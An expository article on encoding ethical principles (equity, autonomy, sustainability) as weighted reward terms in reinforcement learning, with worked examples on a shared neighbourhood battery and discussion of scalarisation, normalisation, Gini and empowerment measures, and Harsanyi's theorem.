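# Ethical principles as weighted reward terms, and what happens when the weights are wrong

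## Rewards, weights and trade-offs

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns by trial and error how to act, guided by a reward, which is a number that scores the results of its actions. Designers mostly use rewards for practical goals, such as points in a game or money saved. In machine ethics, the field that studies how autonomous systems can behave ethically, researchers also use them for principles such as equity, autonomy and sustainability. A common method scores each principle separately, multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and trains the system to maximize the total. The weights determine how much equity the system gives up for a gain in sustainability. Someone has to choose the weights or the procedure that produces them.

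### Learning from a single reward

In an invented example, a neighbourhood shares one large battery, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning decides when the battery charges and which homes it supplies. The numbers given for this controller below are also invented.

At each step, the controller reads the state of its surroundings: the battery's charge, the time, the solar panels' output and each household's power use. It then takes an action, such as charging the battery, waiting or sending power to particular homes. The state changes, partly by chance because the weather varies, and the controller receives a reward, which is a single number. The controller's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the odds of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not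 on the earlier history.

Chasing the largest immediate reward makes for a poor policy. A controller that sends out everything at noon has nothing left for the evening. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, write the return as

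r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much. Because chance plays a part, one policy produces different returns on different days, and training maximises the average over them. That average is the policy's expected return, or its value.

Most standard algorithms find good policies using the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This lets a system improve its estimates one step at a time, without tracing every possible future to its end. The equation holds only if the return is a sum of the rewards at each step, and this condition explains much of the appeal of weights.

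### From one reward to a list

Suppose the residents care about equity (roughly, how evenly the battery serves the households), autonomy (how far residents keep control over their own power use) and sustainability. At every step, the controller can receive a separate number for each, called a reward term. The model then becomes a multi-objective Markov decision process. States, actions and chance work as before, but the reward is now a list of numbers instead of a single number. The value of a policy is also a list, called a value vector, which contains the policy's expected total score for each reward term.

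Say that training could produce four policies, with the scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1. (How an engineer gets a number for equity in the first place is a hard problem of its own.)

| Policy | Equity | Autonomy | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Policies A, B and C each do very well on one principle and poorly or moderately on the other two, while D is a compromise. With a single reward, any two policies would either tie or have a clear winner. Here, A beats B on equity and sustainability but loses on autonomy, and the scores in the table don't determine which is better.

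If one policy scores at least as high as another on every term and higher on at least one, it is better on any sensible view, and economists say that it Pareto-dominates the other. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal. All four battery policies are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any one of them to another means losing something on at least one principle. Choosing among them therefore requires judging which principles matter more.

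### The weighted sum

Scalarisation is the step that turns a value vector into one number, and so puts every policy in a single ranking. The usual form is linear. Write V₁, V₂, V₃ for a policy's scores and w₁, w₂, w₃ for the weights. The total is then

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃

or, for any number of terms, the sum of wᵢVᵢ. The weights are non-negative and add up to one. Adding up to one is only a convention, since doubling every weight would double every total and leave the ranking as it was. Sources differ a little on zero. Roijers and colleagues ask for strictly positive weights, whereas Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, allow a weight of zero, which in effect deletes the term.

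Suppose the battery's designers choose weights of 0.5 for equity, 0.3 for autonomy and 0.2 for sustainability. Policy A then scores 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.55 for B, 0.50 for C and 0.58 for D. A has the highest score, so a controller trained with these weights would behave like A if training went perfectly.

Weights can be read as exchange rates. If equity has a weight of 0.5 and sustainability has a weight of 0.2, one unit of equity is worth 2.5 units of sustainability. Losing 0.1 on equity while gaining 0.25 on sustainability therefore leaves a policy's total reward unchanged.

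Deschamps and colleagues work through a similar sum for a self-driving car. Their passenger is on a budget, in no hurry and prone to back pain, which they translate into weights of 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for saving money and 0.4 for comfort. The car approaches a speed bump. Braking scores −0.4, 0.4 and 2.1 on the three terms, for a weighted total of 1. Accelerating scores 5, −0.2 and −1, for a total of 0, so the car should brake. The 5 for speed is by far the largest number in the example, but its weight reduces it to 0.5. The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the term it multiplies. If the designers had measured speed in units half as large, accelerating would have scored 10 on speed, and the two totals would have been much closer.

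Weighted sums also cannot rank some Pareto-optimal policies first, whatever the weights. The policies that come first for at least one choice of linear weights form what this literature calls the convex hull, which, as Roijers and colleagues point out, differs slightly from the geometer's convex hull. If each policy is a point on a chart, with better scores further out, the policies on the hull are those that touch a taut sheet stretched over the outermost points. A policy in a dent beneath the sheet is not on the hull, even if it is Pareto-optimal. A, B and C lie on the hull, but D sits in a dent, so no choice of weights puts it first.

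People can easily have preferences that no set of linear weights can express. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine owner choosing among three possible sites, two of them rich in a single mineral and one with a modest amount of both. The owner may well prefer the mixed site because it would partly satisfy clients with different interests. But if its yields are low enough, the convex hull contains only the two specialised sites, and no set of linear weights will select the mixed one.

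### Why designers add the terms up

Despite that limitation, the weighted sum is popular, mainly for computational reasons. Multiplication distributes over addition, so weighting the scores at every step and then adding over time gives the same result as adding over time and then weighting the totals. A designer can therefore combine the rewards into one number at each step, before learning starts. This leaves an ordinary single-reward problem, so the Bellman equation holds and existing single-reward algorithms apply unchanged. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) is critical of the approach, granting that it is simple to implement but warning that it may fail to capture the behaviour people intended.

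Other ways of combining scores lose this property. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery truck that serves two large clients and must not neglect either, so they score a policy by the lower of the two clients' totals. Suppose the truck makes five deliveries to each client. Both totals are 5, so the score is 5. But each delivery taken by itself gives one client 1 and the other 0, so the lower figure is always 0, and the scores for the ten deliveries add up to 0. An algorithm trained on these step-by-step scores would learn nothing. Training for the real goal requires a policy that takes account of what each client has received so far, which makes the problem larger and rules out many standard methods.

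There is also a theoretical motive for combining rewards into one number. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Anyone who accepts this will see a list of rewards as an intermediate stage on the way to one number. Roijers and colleagues reply that the conversion takes two steps, each of which can fail. Someone must first specify the scalarisation, and the resulting problem must then have rewards that still add up over time. Linear weights guarantee that the rewards add up, but they don't help anyone specify the scalarisation.

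Choosing the weights is sometimes easy. If the mine owner sells both minerals at known prices, the prices are the weights, and the weighted sum is income. Equity has no market price. In practice, designers often set weights by repeated adjustment. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes this process for a water reservoir and calls it semi-blind. The engineer assigns a large penalty to floods, a reward to power output and a smaller penalty to unmet irrigation demand, trains the system, looks at what it does, then changes the numbers and retrains until the behaviour is acceptable. Doubling the weight on power output does not necessarily double the power, because weights affect outcomes only by changing which policy scores highest. An engineer who stops at the first acceptable result also never learns how much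 better other weights would have done.

### How common the approach is

The fullest count of research on ethical reinforcement learning comes from Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review of work published before 4 January 2024. Their search of seven databases returned 605 results, of which they kept 62 according to their introduction and 48 according to their account of the selection, so any percentage calculated from the review would have an uncertain denominator. Their tables list 22 papers that produced ethical behaviour by changing the reward function and 8 that changed the policy, with a few papers in both groups. Sorted by type of learning, 13 papers use multi-objective methods, 14 use ordinary single-reward methods, 7 infer a reward from human demonstrations and 3 use constrained or safe reinforcement learning. Vishwanath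 and colleagues observe that in many cases the ethical signal is an extra reward alongside goals such as profit or efficiency.

They do not count linear weights separately, and the 13 multi-objective papers are a poor substitute for that count because some multi-objective work avoids linear sums, while some single-reward work uses a weighted sum without calling it one. For example, in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) train some of their agents for a survival game by subtracting 10 points from the game reward whenever an agent kills a harmless creature. The 10 is effectively a weight, since it sets how many points of progress a life is worth.

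Researchers familiar with the wider field describe linear weights as the norm. Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most research either assumes a single objective or treats a simple linear combination as good enough for several. Singh and colleagues reported in 2026 that most multi-objective systems still use a fixed linear formula with hand-chosen weights. Both groups favour alternatives, which gives them some reason to stress how entrenched linear weighting is, but no source here contradicts them.

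More troubling, most of the algorithms that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed come without any statement of whose ethics the system should follow, and most of the papers do not spell out their ethical specification either. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, add that the turn to reinforcement learning has sidelined the philosophical literature that machine ethics used to draw on. The battery example resembles the only family of test cases that Vishwanath and colleagues found had caught on, which concerns sharing resources equitably within a group. A designer who sets the weight on equity at 0.5 in such a case has taken a moral position and, based on the review, probably has not said whose it is.

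### Four positions and three questions

Proposals for improvement fall into four groups. Some researchers keep the weighted sum and have designers set the weights more carefully, by calculating how heavy an ethical term must be or by automatically searching through candidate weights. Others keep the sum but take the weights from the people affected, by asking them or observing their choices. A third group replaces weights with limits or strict priorities. Singh and colleagues, for example, count the game score only while an episode stays within a fixed number of violations. The last group leaves the weights open. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) propose training a range of policies and letting the user, rather than the engineer, choose among them. These groups are divided by three questions. The first is whether principles may be traded against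 each other at all. A weighted sum assumes that they may. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) makes a related distinction between norms, which often demand compliance at all times, and ethics, where a compromise between objectives might be acceptable. The second question is how much behaviour changes when a weight is wrong. If small errors did not change the chosen policy, much of the effort spent on exact weights would be unnecessary. The third is what happens when people's preferences change after training, since a controller with fixed weights will still be following their old preferences.

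## How equity, autonomy and sustainability become numbers

In the battery example, policy A scored 0.9 on equity. To produce such a score, designers must decide what to measure in the neighbourhood and which formula and scale to use. Each decision settles part of the moral question before anyone chooses a weight. Researchers have developed several formulas for equity and sustainability, but far fewer for autonomy.

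### Equity

People disagree about what makes a distribution fair. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) distinguishes individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, from group fairness, which requires similar treatment for different groups. In one of its examples, a power plant must sometimes cut off whole neighbourhoods because demand exceeds supply. If the designers divide the area into fewer, larger neighbourhoods, some people may lose power unnecessarily. The boundaries also affect measurement, because a score based on neighbourhood averages doesn't capture inequality between homes in the same neighbourhood.

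The best-known measure of inequality is the Gini index, which economists use for incomes. For n people with amounts x₁ to xₙ and a mean of m, it is

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over every i and j) / (2n²m)

An index of 0 means perfect equality, and an index near 1 means that one person in a large group has almost everything. Because a higher index is worse, a designer would use 1 − G as the reward term. Suppose policy A delivers 4, 4, 6 and 6 kilowatt-hours a day to four homes. The differences between homes add up to 16, counting each pair twice, and 2n²m is 160, so the index is 0.1 and the equity score is 0.9. If policy B delivers 0, 0, 6 and 14, the index is 0.6 and the score is 0.4.

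The Gini index depends only on relative shares. If policy A delivered half as much to every home, its equity score would still be 0.9. The index also doesn't account for need, so a home with a dialysis machine counts the same as an empty one.

Mannion, Heintz and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, suggest the generalised Gini welfare index, which does respond to amounts. The designer first works out each person's utility, meaning how well that person does by their own standards, and lists the people from worst off to best off. The index is then

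g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + gₙuₙ

where u₁ is the utility of the worst-off person and the multipliers g get smaller, or at least no larger, along the list. An extra unit for the worst-off person therefore adds more to the total than an extra unit for the best-off. The table applies two sets of multipliers to the four homes, using kilowatt-hours as a crude stand-in for utility.

| Kilowatt-hours per home | 1 − Gini | Welfare with 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Welfare with 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
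|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 6, 6 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 0, 0, 6, 14 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The first set of multipliers ranks leaving two homes with nothing above giving every home a little, and the second set reverses that order. The multipliers are a second layer of moral weights inside a term that the designer will also weight. The index also requires someone to compare one person's utility with another's, which is much harder than comparing kilowatt-hours. As with the delivery truck's score, Mannion and colleagues warn that applying the index step by step can produce the wrong behaviour.

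Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, trained controllers on an equity term in a setting close to the battery example. In their simulation, households, offices and a school share power from a small hydroelectric plant, and each building has its own learning controller. They tested several learning algorithms, including one of their own called QSOM. If every controller received the neighbourhood's equity score as its reward, none could learn whether its own action had helped. Each controller's reward is therefore a difference:

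(1 − Hoover index of all buildings' comfort) − (1 − Hoover index of the other buildings' comfort)

The Hoover index is the share of the total that would have to be redistributed to make everyone equal. A building's comfort rises with how much of its needs it meets. Chaput and colleagues say the result compares society's equity now with what it would be if the agent had not acted. The formula differs slightly, because it removes the building from the comparison altogether.

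The difference matters for a building that goes short. If three buildings have a comfort of 0.5 and a fourth has 0.9, the Hoover index is 0.125 with the fourth building and 0 without it, so the fourth building's controller receives −0.125. If the fourth building has a comfort of 0.1 instead, the index is about 0.19 with it and still 0 without it, so its controller receives about −0.19. The formula penalises the fourth building more for being 0.4 below the others than for being 0.4 above them. The larger penalty is useful if the controller could have drawn more power, but if the neighbours had already drained the supply, the controller loses reward for something they did.

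Equity was easy to learn when it was the only goal. Three of the four algorithms that Chaput and colleagues compared averaged 0.99 or 1.00 on equity in every scenario. But a neighbourhood where every building was equally cold would also score this high.

For fairness between groups, Theodorou, Glass and colleagues (2024), in *FRAMM*, use entropy, a measure of how evenly a population is spread over categories. Their system chooses sites for clinical trials, in which ethnic minorities are often underrepresented. Its reward is

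U + λF

where U is the number of patients at the chosen sites minus the number at the rejected sites, divided by the total at all of them. F is the entropy of the enrolled patients' shares in six racial groups: multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign. It is 0 when all patients belong to one group and reaches its maximum, about 1.79, when each group makes up a sixth. The weight λ (lambda) took the values 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 0 meaning that only enrolment counts.

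Theodorou and colleagues illustrate the effect with a randomly selected multiple sclerosis trial. FRAMM's sites lowered the White share of patients from 56.1% to 45.9% and raised the Black share from 18.1% to 26.2%, compared with sites chosen by an earlier system that considers only enrolment. Entropy rose from 1.240 to 1.362, and the trial also enrolled more patients. Across the trials in their study, they report that enrolment rose by up to 14% for Hispanic patients, 27% for Black patients and 60% for Asian patients over an enrolment-only model.

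Entropy doesn't depend on which group is which, or on how large each group is outside the trial. In the case study, FRAMM's choice lowered the Hispanic share slightly, from 15.8% to 15.5%. Theodorou and colleagues put the Hispanic share of the US population at 18.1% and the Black share at 13.4%. The enrolment-only choice already underrepresented Hispanic patients and overrepresented Black patients relative to those figures, and FRAMM's choice moved both shares further from the population, yet entropy clearly rose. More even numbers make sense if the aim is to learn how well a drug works in each group, which is one of the paper's stated reasons for wanting diversity, but F is the wrong term if the aim is for trials to resemble the population.

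### Sustainability

Using a resource sustainably means leaving enough of it for later. The simplest reward term charges for every unit of damage. Sorour, Sadek and Elshalakani (2026), in *Multi-objective inventory optimization using reinforcement learning*, trained a system that decides how much stock a warehouse should order. Its reward in each period is

(profit weight × profit) − (emissions weight × kilograms of CO₂)

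Transport produces most of the emissions. A unit weighs 0.01 tonnes and travels 50 km at 0.336 kg of CO₂ per tonne-kilometre, so each unit adds 0.168 kg. The formula calculates emissions by quantity and not by trip, so ten orders of 100 units emit exactly as much in transit as one order of 1,000, although Sorour and colleagues expected this term to encourage larger and less frequent orders. Storage adds very little per unit and the building's own emissions are fixed, so almost the only way for the system to cut emissions is to order less. When the researchers set the emissions weight to 0.9 and the profit weight to 0.1, all four learning algorithms they tried ordered almost nothing and lost money. A term that distinguished full lorries from half-empty ones, or clean transport from dirty, would have given the system another way to reduce emissions.

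A charge per unit also assumes that each unit does the same harm. That is reasonable for a single warehouse's CO₂, but often false for things that grow. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses a game in which players pick apples from separate patches. Apples regrow faster when more unpicked apples remain nearby, and a patch never recovers once players have taken every apple. Taking the last apple in a patch therefore does far more future harm than taking the first, but a per-apple charge is the same for both.

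An alternative is to penalise only what exceeds a fixed budget. If H is the harvest and B is the budget, the term is

−max(0, H − B)

With a budget of 100 fish, catching 90 brings no penalty and catching 120 brings a penalty of 20 points. A penalty of one point per fish would deduct 90 and 120 points, so it would discourage fishing even when the stock was healthy. The budget formula does not penalize fishing up to the limit and gives no reward for staying well below it. It depends on a good choice of B, the budget. A budget that suits an average year may be far too high after a bad one, and in the apple game, players could meet a budget for the whole orchard while stripping one patch bare. The penalty can also be too small. If each fish over the limit loses one point but sells for two, a system that ignores the future will keep fishing.

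Chaput and colleagues' over-consumption term is also based on excess. It measures the energy the buildings over-consume as a share of all the energy they use or store, and each building's contribution to that excess. They point out that a controller can satisfy this term by consuming nothing, so they combine it with comfort.

Some systems have no separate sustainability term. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) describes an agent that sets fishing quotas in a simulation and receives the harvest as its reward. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), an agent hands out resources from a common pool to players who may put some back, and its goal is to maximize the players' total surplus over all rounds. The game ends if the pool runs out. Both designs rely on the loss of later rewards to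 discourage the agent from exhausting the stock.

Whether a system conserves fish depends on the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. At a discount factor of 0.9, leaving a tonne of fish in the sea increases the total reward only if it grows by more than about 11% before the next step, because 1/0.9 is about 1.11. A system that maximises discounted harvest could therefore get the highest total reward by fishing out a slow-growing species. The discount factor then acts as a sustainability weight, though few people would think of choosing it as a moral decision.

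Researchers also measure sustainability after the fact. In another apple-picking game, *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) records what fraction of the episode has passed when players collect each apple, then averages those fractions. Perfectly even picking scores 0.5, while a group that strips the trees early scores lower. This works as a diagnostic but would make a poor reward, because a player who picked a single apple at the halfway point would also score 0.5, and one who waited until the end would score close to 1.

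### Autonomy

Respect for human autonomy is one of four ethical principles for trustworthy AI that Mannion and colleagues take from the European Commission's expert group. It means at least that people's decisions should stand and that people should have a worthwhile range of options.

For the first part, the obvious term is a penalty each time the machine overrides someone. The battery controller might lose one point whenever it switches off a heater that a resident has turned on. Published terms of this kind are scarce, and one of the closest penalises the opposite event. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a person supervises a self-driving car during training and takes over when it behaves badly. The reward includes a penalty at the moment of takeover but none at later steps, because by then the person is driving.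 This penalty measures disapproval of the machine's driving, whereas an autonomy term would need to record when the machine overrules a human.

Even a proper override penalty would miss much of what autonomy involves. A controller could avoid the penalty by offering residents only one option. A simple count of overrides would also treat a delayed dishwasher the same as a cold bedroom.

The second part of autonomy has a better-developed formula, called empowerment. It measures how far a person's actions can still affect what happens. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define a person's empowerment in state s as

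E(s) = the maximum of I(A; S | s)

where A is a sequence of the person's actions and S is the state in which they end up. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum runs over all the ways in which the person might choose actions. If every action has a certain result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different outcomes within reach. Counting in bits, a resident with 8 reachable outcomes scores 3 and a resident with 16 scores 4.

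Du and colleagues add this to a robot's ordinary reward:

original reward + c × the person's empowerment

where c is a weight. They illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. Opening every door achieves no more than opening the two that lead somewhere different and usable, so the robot has no need to guess where the person wants to go.

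One experiment compared a robot that guesses a person's goal with one that maximises the person's empowerment without guessing. In a simulated grid, heavy blocks trap a person who is trying to reach a particular square, and the robot can move the blocks. When the blocks surrounded a person at the centre of the grid, the robot that inferred the goal from two candidates succeeded every time, as long as one of them was correct. When neither was correct, it succeeded in 55% of trials, and when it treated every square as a possible goal, it succeeded in 50%. It sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted to reach. The robot that maximised empowerment succeeded every time but was slower. The person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the guessing robot had the correct goal among its two candidates.

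Computing empowerment exactly is too slow for work with real people, so Du and colleagues also built a faster substitute. The system simulates possible futures and measures how widely the final states are spread. In a video game where users land a spacecraft with the system's help, the substitute significantly increased their success rate. But spread is only a rough measure of choice, because two outcomes far apart can score higher than a dozen close together.

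The deeper limitation is that empowerment counts outcomes whether or not the person wants them. A resident who can set the heater to sixteen barely different temperatures has more empowerment than one who can choose among eight very different uses of the same power. The designer must also choose how far ahead to count outcomes. With several people, increasing one person's empowerment can reduce another's. Reserving a full battery for one household gives it more options and leaves its neighbours with fewer, so the designer has to decide how to share empowerment, which is a question of equity.

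Outside reinforcement learning, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson built medical-ethics systems that treat respect for autonomy as a graded duty, which an action can satisfy or violate to different degrees. Their later system GenEth, as Chaput and colleagues describe it, derives a logical formula from ethicists' decisions in a set of cases and uses it to choose the action in new ones. Such grades could become reward terms, but GenEth uses them in a rule for single decisions rather than in a score that accumulates over time.

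Autonomy is the least developed of the three principles as a reward term. Designers can choose among several tested measures of inequality, and they can measure emissions in kilograms. For autonomy, the only worked-out reward term here is empowerment, which covers only the range of a person's options. Chaput and colleagues' energy study, the closest published counterpart to the battery, has terms for equity, over-consumption and comfort but none for autonomy.

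### Penalties for breaches, rewards for good acts

Where a principle has no natural measure, designers can build a term from rules. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, offer a general recipe. They observe that morality has a minimum that everyone must meet and ideals that go beyond it. Ethicists call good acts that nobody is obliged to do supererogatory, and charity is the usual example. A moral value therefore needs two components, and the ethical reward is their sum:

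R_N + R_E

The first component, R_N, subtracts 1 for each norm the agent breaches, either by doing something forbidden or by failing to do something obligatory. The second, R_E, rewards praiseworthy actions. The designer grades actions from −1 for strongly blameworthy to 1 for strongly praiseworthy, and R_E equals the grade if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The agent loses no reward for an action that is blameworthy but permitted, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues don't want to restrict the agent beyond its norms.

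The researchers use a small game about civility as their example. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which might hit another agent, or take a detour to the bin. Hitting the other agent breaches a norm and earns an ethical reward of −1, while using the bin is praiseworthy and earns 1. The agent also receives an individual reward of 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for each step. The researchers then calculate a weight for the ethical reward and add the weighted reward to the individual one.

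Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises R_N + R_E commits no breaches and earns as much praise as possible, assuming that at least one policy can do both. If none can, praise can offset breaches within the ethical term itself. A policy that breached one norm in order to perform two fully praiseworthy acts would score −1 + 2 = 1 and beat a policy that did neither. The assumption excludes such cases, which is a large concession because researchers in the field are often interested in them.

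The recipe suits autonomy quite well, because autonomy often concerns particular acts. The battery's designers could forbid the controller to switch off anything a resident has marked as essential, and reward it with 0.5 for offering a choice of charging times. They would have to watch for the controller making repeated offers just to collect the 0.5, which would be an error in the term itself, not its weight. Equity fits less well because it describes a pattern across homes and over time, which can be unfair even if no single action breaches a norm. The recipe also allows larger or smaller rewards for praiseworthy acts, but the penalty for a breach is always exactly 1, however serious the breach, unless the designer writes several norms that cover the same act.

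### Units and effective weights

As the speed-bump example showed, a weight's effect depends on the scale of its term. The battery's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 put policy A first when all three scores ran from 0 to 1. Suppose an engineer reports sustainability on a scale from 0 to 10 without changing the weights or the policies. Policy C, the most sustainable, now wins with 2.12, ahead of A at 1.57, D at 1.48 and B at 1.27. A term's effective weight is its nominal weight multiplied by its range. For sustainability this is 0.2 × 10 = 2, four times that of equity, even though its nominal weight is the smallest of the three.

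Only some reward terms have natural units. Mannion and colleagues ask whether a self-driving car should lose 10, 100 or 1,000,000 points for hitting a piece of street furniture, and conclude that any such figure is arbitrary. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue more generally that moral objectives usually lack a common scale, so any reward that combines them is sensitive to the scales designers happen to pick.

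Nominal weights can be misleading, as the inventory study shows. Sorour and colleagues call weights of 0.5 and 0.5 the "balance" case. At those weights, their most profitable algorithm earned about 1.14 million cost units and emitted about 7,750 kg of CO₂, so profit added roughly 147 times as much to the reward as emissions subtracted. The paper does not describe any rescaling of the two terms. Averages across the four algorithms differed by about 150,000 in profit but only 193 in emissions, which gives a learning algorithm little incentive to reduce emissions.

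The same weights put a price of one cost unit on each kilogram of CO₂. If that unit were a dollar, the price would be $1,000 per tonne, far more than any country's carbon tax. Even a weight this high can have little influence on behaviour, because each unit of stock costs 100 to buy and emits only 0.168 kg in transit, so emissions barely affect the total.

The arithmetic also casts doubt on one of the study's explanations. Sorour and colleagues attribute the collapse in ordering at weights of 0.1 and 0.9 to a profit signal too weak to influence behaviour. But at those weights, the profit and emissions from the balanced case would still contribute about 114,000 and −7,000, so ordering should have earned a large net reward. The cause may be how the algorithms learn, or rescaling that the paper doesn't report.

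FRAMM's λ is just as hard to interpret without its units. Because U subtracts rejected patients from chosen ones, moving 1% of all available patients from rejected sites to chosen sites raises U by 0.02. In the case study, entropy rose by 0.122. At λ = 1, that rise adds as much to the reward as moving 6% of the available patients to chosen sites, and at λ = 8 it adds as much as moving 49%. A hospital director could debate those percentages far more sensibly than whether λ should be 1 or 8.

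The usual remedy is normalisation, which puts every term on the same scale:

(score − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

Rescaling helps, but someone has to define the worst and best values. In the inventory study, the four algorithms' average emissions ranged from 7,612 to 7,805 kg. If the designer sets the 0-to-1 scale to run from zero emissions to the highest average, the cleanest and dirtiest algorithms differ by 0.025. If the scale runs from the lowest average to the highest, they differ by 1, which gives emissions forty times the effective weight. Theoretical limits can also mislead. The Gini index for four homes cannot exceed 0.75, so an equity score of 1 − G never falls below 0.25, and a designer who assumes it runs from 0 to 1 overstates its range by a third.

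Chaput and colleagues scale observations and actions to between 0 and 1, because a dimension with a wider range would gain importance and bias the learning. But one controller can still change some reward terms more than others. Their smaller neighbourhood has 26 buildings. If each had a comfort of 0.5 and one raised its own to 0.9, its comfort term would gain 0.4 and its equity term would lose about 0.03. If the two terms had equal weights, comfort would have about fourteen times as much influence on that decision as equity.

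Mannion and colleagues propose avoiding invented scales by recording events. The reward for an event is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a separate step rates how good or bad the event is. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' penalty of 1 per breach is similar. But the size of each total then depends on how often the event can happen, instead of on the choice of units. If the controller can interrupt a household's dishwasher every day but can cause a blackout only once a year, the yearly totals can reach 365 for interruptions and 1 for blackouts, and the separate step has to correct for the difference.

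### Adding or multiplying

Designers can also multiply scores, which makes a low score on one principle harder to offset with a high score on another. A policy that scores 0.1 on one principle and 0.9 on another has the same equally weighted average, 0.5, as a policy that scores 0.5 on both, because averaging lets a high score offset a low one at a fixed rate. The product is 0.09 for the first policy and 0.25 for the second.

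Chaput and colleagues tested both forms on over-consumption and comfort. Their sum weights over-consumption at 0.8 and comfort at 0.2, and their product has no weights. In the smaller neighbourhood with averaged daily demand, QSOM scored 0.91 on the sum and 0.85 on the product. The product score is arguably more reassuring, although it is lower. A weighted sum of 0.91 could combine a perfect over-consumption score with a comfort score of only 0.55, but if both scores stay between 0 and 1, an average product of 0.85 means that each averages at least 0.85.

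Multiplication changes the ranking of the battery policies too. The product of the three scores is 0.18 for A and D and 0.144 for B and C, so D, the compromise that no linear weights could put first, now ties with A for first place. To give principles different importance in a product, designers raise each score to a power. Exponents of 0.33 for equity, 0.37 for autonomy and 0.30 for sustainability put D ahead. Taking logarithms turns this weighted product into a weighted sum of logarithms, in which a fall in one principle's score from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the total as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

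Products have a clear advantage over sums because changing a term's units doesn't change how policies rank. Reporting sustainability out of 10, for example, multiplies every policy's result by the same factor. Moving the zero point can still change the ranking. Two scores of −0.5 multiply to 0.25, which would turn two failures into a success, so every term must stay positive. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* rejects a related idea, multiplying an agent's reward by 0 whenever it violates a norm, for two reasons. If the reward was already negative, the violation would improve it, and once one violation had brought the reward to 0, a second would carry no further penalty.

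Multiplying the scores for each principle also creates the timing problem seen in the delivery truck example. A system rewarded with this product at each step learns to keep the principles in balance at every step, which is stricter than balancing them over a day or a year.

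## Calculating weights so that the ethical terms prevail

Once the reward terms exist, a designer can fix the weights before training and publish them, so that anyone can recompute the totals and dispute the numbers. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) points out that the existing proofs that a learning algorithm will converge on an optimal policy also hold for a weighted sum. In some cases, the designer can also prove that the optimal policy puts ethics first. The best-known theoretical argument for weighted sums is older and comes from welfare economics.

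### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi proved that social utility must be a weighted sum of the utilities of a society's members, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking of options, if three conditions hold. First, each member ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, with likelier outcomes counting for more. Second, the ranking for society as a whole also follows expected utility. Third, if every member is indifferent between two prospects, the social ranking treats them as equal. If the social ranking must also favour any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, the weights are positive.

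The proof relies on the fact that, under expected utility, a coin toss between two options is worth exactly halfway between them, both for each member and for society. So whenever every member's utility moves halfway from one option to another, social utility must move halfway too. Weighted sums have this property, but products and minimums don't.

The theorem can be applied to the shared battery by replacing people with principles. If two policies with the same expected scores always rank equally, and the overall ranking follows expected utility, then the ranking must be a weighted sum. Defenders of weights can also use this reasoning to reply about policy D, the compromise that no linear weights could put first. A controller that picked A with probability 42%, B with 42% and C with 16% would average 0.61 on equity, 0.61 on autonomy and 0.522 on sustainability. It would beat D on all three,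 so a designer who cares only about expected scores has no reason to want D.

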